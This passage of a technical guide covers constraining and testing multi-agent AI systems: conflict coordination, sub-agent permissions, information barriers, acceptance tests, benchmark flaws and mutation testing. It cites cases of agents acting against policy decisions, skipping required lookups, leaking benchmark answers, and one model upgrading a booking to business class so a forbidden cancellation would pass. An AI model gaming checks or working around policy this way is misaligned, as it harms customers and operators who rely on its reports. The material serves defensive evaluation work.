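Both agents reported success, but the copy would have sent customers to faulty software at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the correct version. OpenKedge's conflict test would catch this only if someone had defined a rule requiring the copy to match the repaired service. Claim Plane could catch it if Agent B had declared that it relied on the version.

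In CoAgent, the system proposed by Lyu and colleagues, each tool also declares what it reads and changes, but the system notifies agents of conflicts instead of making them wait. CoAgent ranks the agents at the start and lets them work at the same time. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked agent, which uses its model to determine whether its plan needs repair. In the recorded case, Agent B would correct the version in its trial copy and keep the rest of its work.

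Notifications go only down the ranking because two-way notifications could continue forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. The higher-ranked agent must set x to half of y, and the lower-ranked agent must set y to half of x. The first sets x to 4, then the second sets y to 2, and both are finished. If the first also had to respond to the new y, it would set x to 1, the second would set y to 0.5, and so on.

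When a change arrives after one that should have followed it, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked change and reapplies it in the right order. Every reversible tool therefore needs a compensating action prepared in advance. CoAgent holds back emails and payments until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of office and cluster tasks they had designed to conflict, with ten trials each. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

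| Method | Speed compared with taking turns | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 times | Correct in 13% of trials |
| Locks held for the whole task | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Restart an agent after a conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial; 1.83 times the tokens |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | About 5 points less accurate than taking turns; 1.15 times the tokens |

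Locks did badly here because agents read many things and kept them locked while waiting for the model's output. MasuGate avoids much of this delay because it locks shared facts only while it checks and makes a change. CoAgent's advantage would be smaller in normal use than in the ten pairs, since tasks that rarely conflict would cause few deadlocks or restarts.

CoAgent's remaining errors came from the models, which misjudged whether a notification mattered in five of the 100 trials. Such a mistake can leave a conflict unresolved without any error message. Claim Plane's fixed rules avoid this problem for declared conflicts, but they make agents wait even when the conflict turns out to be harmless. No experiment compares the two systems on the same tasks.

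Both systems depend on complete declarations, which are hard to obtain. Lyu and colleagues cite S-Bus, which tried to infer agents' reads from their web traffic but couldn't detect 74% of them on a coding benchmark. CoAgent requires agents to use tools with declared effects instead of a general shell. A separate agent, which can inspect the system but not change it, writes new tools when needed. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster tasks, of which 63 were completed, compared with 45 using a shell. Only one working agent ran at a time in this comparison, so the gain came from better tools rather than conflict handling.

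CoAgent also doesn't decide whose change should take precedence, so a builder still needs a rule like OpenKedge's. If the owner and an agent give a shop different statuses, CoAgent preserves the order set at the start, and the lower-ranked party's change stands because it comes last.

### Keeping a sub-agent within its parent's authority

An agent often starts sub-agents to handle parts of its task. A sub-agent should have only the permissions that its parent holds and its own job requires. If the cost-cutting agent is allowed to stop servers A and B, a sub-agent it starts to deal with A needs no access to B. The policy engine should calculate these permissions, because planted text could lead the parent to grant too many.

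Codex applies only part of this rule. According to *The Multi-Agent Coordination Problem* (2026), its sub-agents share the parent's sandbox and approval settings, and a depth limit can stop them from starting their own sub-agents. A sub-agent therefore can't gain access its parent lacks, but it may inherit access it doesn't need.

Giving each sub-agent narrow permissions doesn't guarantee that their combined work is acceptable. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version for testing and may direct customers to the selected version, but it must not send customers to unreviewed code. If one sub-agent selects an unreviewed version and another directs customers to it, they break that rule even though each action is permitted.

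In this system, the user or a trusted service first approves a structured description of the whole task. It lists the permitted resources and sequences of actions, the results that must never occur, and duties such as completing a review. When an agent wants to delegate work, change its plan or combine sub-agents' results, it submits a structured description of the new work. Software checks the new description against the original task and every task in between, and checks each action again just before it takes effect. An agent's written explanation can't add any authority.

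The software allows sub-agents' results to be combined only after it has examined the orders in which their actions could occur. In the release example, it would reject any plan that could redirect customers before the review.

Zhu and Wang tested this on 48 cases in which the agent's plan had drifted beyond the approved task and 48 similar harmless cases. The system prevented every forbidden result and completed all the harmless cases. A simpler check of only the sequence of actions let 11 of the drifted cases run to completion. The violations in those 11 cases involved the wrong resources, outdated information or results combined without the required check.

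These scores show that the rules work when someone has described the task completely. Every case used a limited set of defined actions, and the tests did not measure how well software could turn an ordinary request into a complete task description. The method also covers only agents working for one user on one approved task.

### Breaching an information barrier together

Agents can also break a rule together by exchanging information. In the bank example from Kaptein and colleagues, an advisory agent reads a confidential deal file, then hands a task to a trading agent. If the task is to analyse the shares of a takeover target, the request itself could reveal the deal. The trading agent's answer could also give the advisory agent information that it must not combine with the deal data.

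Once the policy engine's shared record shows that the advisory agent has opened the deal file, the engine blocks any later action by that agent involving the trading side, including a request to a trading agent. Neither agent's permissions need to change.

The shared record has to be current. In the product that Kaptein and colleagues describe, updates can take time to reach all the running agents, so the engine might approve a request before it has recorded that the agent read the deal file. Kaptein and colleagues accept this delay for most rules but suggest stricter coordination for the most sensitive barriers. A builder could withhold the file from the agent until the engine has updated the record.

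When an agent delegates a task to a sub-agent, the parent agent's history may not show where the information came from. If an advisory agent asks a sub-agent for a market summary and the sub-agent reads the deal file, the parent's history contains only the summary. Kaptein and colleagues recommend passing back at least the highest sensitivity level of the data the sub-agent read and any barriers that apply to that data. They leave open whether a sub-agent's violations should also count against its parent.

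Agents in a team may also be less likely to notice such problems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) compared single agents with teams on two software projects and ten consulting proposals. Agents in teams checked less often for safety failures affecting the whole system, and more often ignored problems or treated them as someone else's responsibility. More capable models showed no clear improvement. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but either a designated safety lead or a coordinator that published safety requirements restored the behaviour seen in single agents. A safety lead could look for harmful combinations that no rule covers, but known barriers still belong in the policy engine, because the lead is also a model and can make mistakes.

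## Testing whether the constraints work

A forgotten scope, an unlabelled tool or a policy engine left in logging mode causes no error message. The agent keeps working, and nobody notices the gap until a harmful action gets through. To find such gaps earlier, a builder has to attempt forbidden actions. The safest place to do this is a test copy that has the same rules, network settings and kinds of keys as the real system but contains nothing valuable.

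### An acceptance procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a perfect score on forbidden cases means little if some actions never reach the check.

| Step | Test for the cost-cutting agent | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that every listed action reaches the check | Set the policy to deny everything, then try each change in the inventory by every known route | Nothing changes, and the log shows every attempt |
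| 2. Replay allowed and forbidden cases | Propose terminating an idle server, then a busy one | Only the idle server goes |
| 3. Vary arguments, order and timing | Use amounts just inside and outside each limit; start traffic on the idle server after the approval | The decision changes where the policy says it should |
| 4. Cut off the policy engine | Stop it, delay its answer, then withhold a fact it needs | No change goes through |
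| 5. Run agents concurrently | Have two agents each propose a purchase when the budget covers only one | Exactly one purchase goes through |
| 6. Measure completed tasks with and without the constraint | Run the same tasks both ways | The loss of useful work is acceptable |

The tester should read each result from the target itself rather than rely on error messages.

Comparing the rules with the full list of tools can reveal actions that nobody considered. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into a graph of steps and guides an agent through them. An automatic comparison found one telecom tool, for turning off roaming, that no step authorised. The policy lets the agent turn roaming on but not off, so the omission was correct, though someone had to read the policy to find out.

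**Replayed cases.** The expected answers should come from the original policy, because a translation of it may contain mistakes. PolicyGuard, an earlier filter by the same team, checks actions against a checklist that models wrote and reviewed. The team then compared all 48 items with the airline's policy by hand. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the checklist repeatedly allowed three free bags where the policy allows four. Test cases based on the checklist would have contained the same error.

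Recorded runs are an easy source of test cases that the rules should allow. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a tool that replays them against new rules before release. One rule, which required confirmation before a booking, blocked five of the six bookings in runs that had passed the benchmark. The rule may be faulty, or the benchmark may have accepted bookings without confirmation, so a person has to read the blocked calls.

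**Order and accumulation.** Some test cases should be forbidden sequences in which each step is permitted on its own, like the workflows described in *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026). If a company allows refunds of up to $100 each and $200 per customer, the tester should try three $90 refunds to the same customer, which total $270.

**Failures of the check.** Tests should make the check fail after it has blocked an action, as well as before the first action. Kang and colleagues did both with PolicyGuide's verifier, the model that judges each step. They report that when it failed just after a block, the next attempt went through in all 13 cases. A test that ended after the first block would have missed this. They designed PolicyGuide to guide agents rather than to guarantee enforcement, and they suggest failing closed, which would block actions whenever the verifier fails, as an extension.

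**Concurrency.** Agents may collide only occasionally, so the tester should repeat this step many times. Adding a short pause between the check and the change makes a race more likely to appear.

### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Harmful actions allowed ÷ harmful actions attempted | It is zero if the check blocks everything |
| False-block rate | Harmless actions blocked ÷ harmless actions attempted | It is zero if the check blocks nothing |
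| Task completion | Tasks completed within the policy ÷ tasks attempted | It is too high if the scorer looks only at the result |
| Delay | Added time per action or task, including the slowest cases | It looks low if the check skips slow lookups |
| Coverage | Routes that reach the check ÷ all known routes | It is 100% if the inventory omits the missing route |

ToolGuard, an IBM system that turns a written policy into code, illustrates the conflict between the first three. Kang and colleagues tested it on the airline tasks of τ²-bench with an agent running on GPT-5.4. In tasks where the agent had to refuse a request, ToolGuard raised the success rate from 86.5% to 96.9%. In tasks where it had to make a permitted change, success fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. Overall success fell from 64.0% to 57.5%, so a report that gave only the refusal results would wrongly make ToolGuard look like a clear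 improvement.

Task completion rates can also mislead by making effective constraints look harmful. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), an agent had to answer requests without revealing or changing protected data. As the researchers added layers of protection, the share of requests it fulfilled fell from 75.1% to 66.2%, but the share that was both safe and useful rose from 21.8% to 63.0%. The second measure is better because many of the earlier successes had been unsafe.

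The delay a constraint adds can also cancel out its benefit. PolicyGuide raised success on permitted airline changes to 58.7%, but it calls a model each time the customer writes. The average retail conversation took 193.6 seconds with PolicyGuide, compared with 34.6 seconds without it.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a check stops all of 300 forbidden actions. If each trial is independent and has the same chance p of failure, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

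p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A check that misses 1% of harmful actions would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 300 trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | The true failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test that finds only a few failures also leaves the true failure rate uncertain. In one experiment from *The Agent Knew* (2026), agents saw the policy's decision and acted against it in one of 95 cases. The measured rate is 1.1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 5.7%.

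To measure the miss rate, the builder needs all 300 trials to be harmful attempts. If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a recording of ordinary work would need about 300,000 calls to include 300 harmful ones, so testers usually have to construct the harmful cases. Measuring the false-block rate requires a separate set of harmless cases, preferably from real work.

Running 30 cases ten times each does not give 300 independent trials. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same input every time, and models often do nearly the same. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Fable 5 got a perfect score in every repeat of several tasks.

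Kang's results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. With ToolGuard, 57.5% of airline attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance, all four attempts would have succeeded in about 11% of tasks. The actual figure was 52%, because most tasks either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. A common correction is

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of trials, m is the number of repeats per case and ρ is the correlation between repeats, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. The ToolGuard results imply a ρ of about 0.91, so its 200 trials were worth about 54 independent ones. New cases are therefore usually more informative than more repeats.

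Reusing a test also weakens it. If a builder corrects the rules after each failure and reruns the same 300 cases until they all pass, the final score shows mainly that the rules fit those cases. The builder should keep a separate set of cases for the final test and replace it once its results have influenced the rules.

The 1% limit doesn't apply to an attacker either, because an attacker looks for cases where the constraints fail and then repeats them. A company that expects attacks should have independent testers search for weaknesses, and treat any successful attack as a fault to fix rather than as one failure in 300.

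### What the benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks can help a builder compare models and checks, but they don't include the company's own tools and rules. τ²-bench scores the final state of the database and, in some tasks, what the agent told the customer. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* table for airline tasks with 80.0%. OpenRouter uses this table to compare the companies that host models, so it doesn't rank the most capable models.

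*BMMS* (2026) describes three other benchmarks from 2026 that examine how the agent reached the result. MAC-Bench tests whether groups of agents follow 847 rules while someone tries to manipulate them, JourneyBench checks customer support against a company's operating procedures, and CompliBench tests how well models detect violations in conversations.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the result and the process separately. Its 120 tasks cover banking, healthcare and four other regulated fields. In one task, a bank must tell a customer who disputes a payment that a written confirmation is required and where to send it. An agent can file the dispute correctly without telling the customer this. Seven models made 840 attempts. The result was right in 69.3% of them, but only 13.8% also passed the process check.

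A model judge identified most of the process failures. An expert who reviewed 120 runs used to develop the judge agreed with 95.4% of the failures it reported but only 69.7% of the passes. The share of fully compliant runs may therefore be lower than 13.8%.

CXBench also compares two ways of making the change. In its normal mode, the agent prepares a draft, and other software submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. With GPT-5.4, 20.8% of runs passed both checks in this mode, compared with 0.8% when the agent submitted changes directly, but most of the gap came from extra checks that the scorer applied to direct submission. When Yu and colleagues removed these and rescored the same recordings, direct submission reached 18.3%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. Separating proposals from execution controlled who submitted the change, but there is no sign that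 it made the rest of the conversation more compliant.

Answer keys and scorers can be wrong too. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks and found errors such as these:

- LegalBench's scorer deleted decimal points in tax answers, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.
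- In RuleArena, 27 of 300 tax answers were wrong because a program had left out a step that the written instructions require.
- In TheAgentCompany, an agent had to tell managers what their equipment cost and whether the budget covered it. Replies that reversed the verdict on the budget got full marks if the totals were right.
- A WorkArena++ task allowed at most one hour between appointments, but the scorer accepted gaps of up to 24 hours.

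Xiao and Cai chose these benchmarks deliberately, so the audit doesn't show how common such errors are. A builder can guard against them by first testing the scorer on a few answers known to be right and a few known to be wrong.

Benchmark answers can also leak into the agent under test. In December 2025, the maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples contained cases from the test.

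### Right results with skipped checks

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and says they booked it this morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the database ends up correct and τ²-bench counts the run as a success, even though the agent might have done the same for a customer who lied.

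In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) call it a near miss when an agent reaches the correct final result without looking up the facts that the policy requires it to know. Their software finds each change in a recorded run, works out which facts the policy requires for that change, and searches the earlier steps for any lookup that supplied them.

They ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. Depending on the model, 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent tried to change something were near misses. Models that broke the policy less often didn't reliably have fewer near misses. These rates depend on the quality of the detector. On about 400 hand-labelled runs, code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the near misses a person had found, while code written by GPT-5.1-Codex produced many false alarms.

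Kang and colleagues used the same idea to compare PolicyGuide with PolicyGuard and with an unguarded agent. For airline and retail, they counted successful changes made without a required lookup. For telecom, two of them listed required steps, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it, and checked 160 runs of each system against the list.

| System | Airline changes without a required lookup | Retail changes without a required lookup | Telecom runs with the right result | Telecom runs with the right result and all required steps |
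|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 25.4% | 47.6% | 79 | 28 |
| PolicyGuard | 32.5% | 47.3% | 88 | 21 |
| PolicyGuide | 15.6% | 34.7% | 142 | 90 |

With PolicyGuard, the telecom agent got the right result slightly more often, in 88 runs instead of 79, but it followed the whole procedure in 21 runs, down from 28. PolicyGuide did much better on both measures, although the agent still skipped or misordered a step in 52 of its 142 successes.

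The score also depends on which audit is used. The lookup audit gave all three systems a perfect score of zero near misses in telecom because it couldn't represent most of that policy's requirements, such as what the customer had agreed to or the order of repairs. A score of zero can therefore mean that the audit couldn't check the relevant requirements.

Scoring only the outcome can also give credit for a forbidden workaround. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline run in which GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. The policy doesn't permit this, but the run got full credit on τ²-bench because the expected outcome was a cancellation.

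How serious a near miss is depends on the design. ToolGuard's code looks up the booking date itself before a cancellation, so an agent that skips this lookup can't cause a forbidden cancellation by doing so. With direct access, the agent's lookup may be the only protection. *The Agent Knew* suggests that skipped lookups lead to violations. Two thirds of the forbidden cancellations by one open model, gpt-oss, involved reservations it had never read.

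### Breaking the system to test the tests

Acceptance tests may pass because the system works or because they can't detect its faults. Mutation testing distinguishes the two cases. The tester copies the system, introduces one deliberate fault into the copy and runs the tests on it. If they all still pass, a test is missing.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, applied this method to ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK. In a customer service example, one agent receives requests and hands them to either an agent that answers questions or one that changes seats. The software could remove the hand-over to the question-answering agent, or let that agent change seats. It could make 14 kinds of change in all, including faulty tools, swapped instructions and deleted agents.

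They tested 1,084 faulty versions with GPT-4.1 mini, an older model, and ran each test three times. A fault counted as detected if at least two of the three runs differed from the original system's usual behaviour. They used three definitions of a difference: a change in the tools and hand-overs used, a change in the result or the order of steps, and a successful call that the original system forbids.

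There were four sets of tests. One imitated a developer's quick tests of the agents closest to the start of the workflow. Another imitated a benchmark by testing each agent and one of its tools. A random set covered 10% of the workflow's parts. The full set had a test for every agent, every permitted tool, every hand-over and every forbidden combination of agent and tool.

| Set of tests | Changed tools or hand-overs detected | Changed results or steps detected | Forbidden calls detected |
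|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's quick tests | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| Benchmark style | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random 10% | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |
| Full set | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full set scored perfectly because the percentages include only faults that its tests could detect. It also contains more tests than the others. The faults that the smaller sets missed are more informative, particularly those that made a forbidden call possible. A missing hand-over usually makes some task fail, but an extra permission causes no failure, and the agent may not use it during the test.

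Detection rates were lowest, at 19% to 28%, for faults that deleted a restriction. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute this to agents rarely using their new freedom. But elsewhere they explain that the tool remained unavailable after the deletion because nothing had granted access to it, so these figures are weak evidence about dangerous permissions. When the fault did grant access, the smaller sets detected between 49% and 62% of cases by a change in results or steps.

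For the cost-cutting agent, a builder could delete the rule that protects busy servers in the test copy, or raise a spending limit from $100 to $1,000. At least one forbidden case should then go through and make the acceptance tests fail. Testing every restriction takes many cases. In the ten workflows, 248 of the 403 parts were forbidden combinations. Some of these tests don't need a model, because software can generate the forbidden calls from the list of permissions and send them straight to the enforcement point. The result then doesn't depend on whether an agent happens to try them.
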